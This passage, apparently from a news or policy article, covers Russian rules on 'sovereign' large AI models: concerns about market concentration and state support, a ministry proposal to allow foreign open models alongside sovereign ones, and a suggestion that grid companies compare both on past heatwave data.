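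Firm.One warns that few companies can enter the market for large models, because developing them takes so much money, computing power and data. The law also gives the companies that succeed state support and possibly reserved customers, so competition authorities might treat them as dominant firms. An operator limited to sovereign models might have only two suppliers to choose from in 2027, and little power to demand test results from either.

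Participants in the government's discussions disagree about how strict the rules should be. Some would allow only sovereign models, while others want to let companies install open models and train them further. The ministry proposes letting organisations that use a sovereign model run a foreign open model alongside it. Shadaev says this would show where the foreign models do better and push Russian developers to improve. If grid companies tested both models on the same past heatwaves and published the errors, the government would have the performance figures it needs before deciding which models to require.
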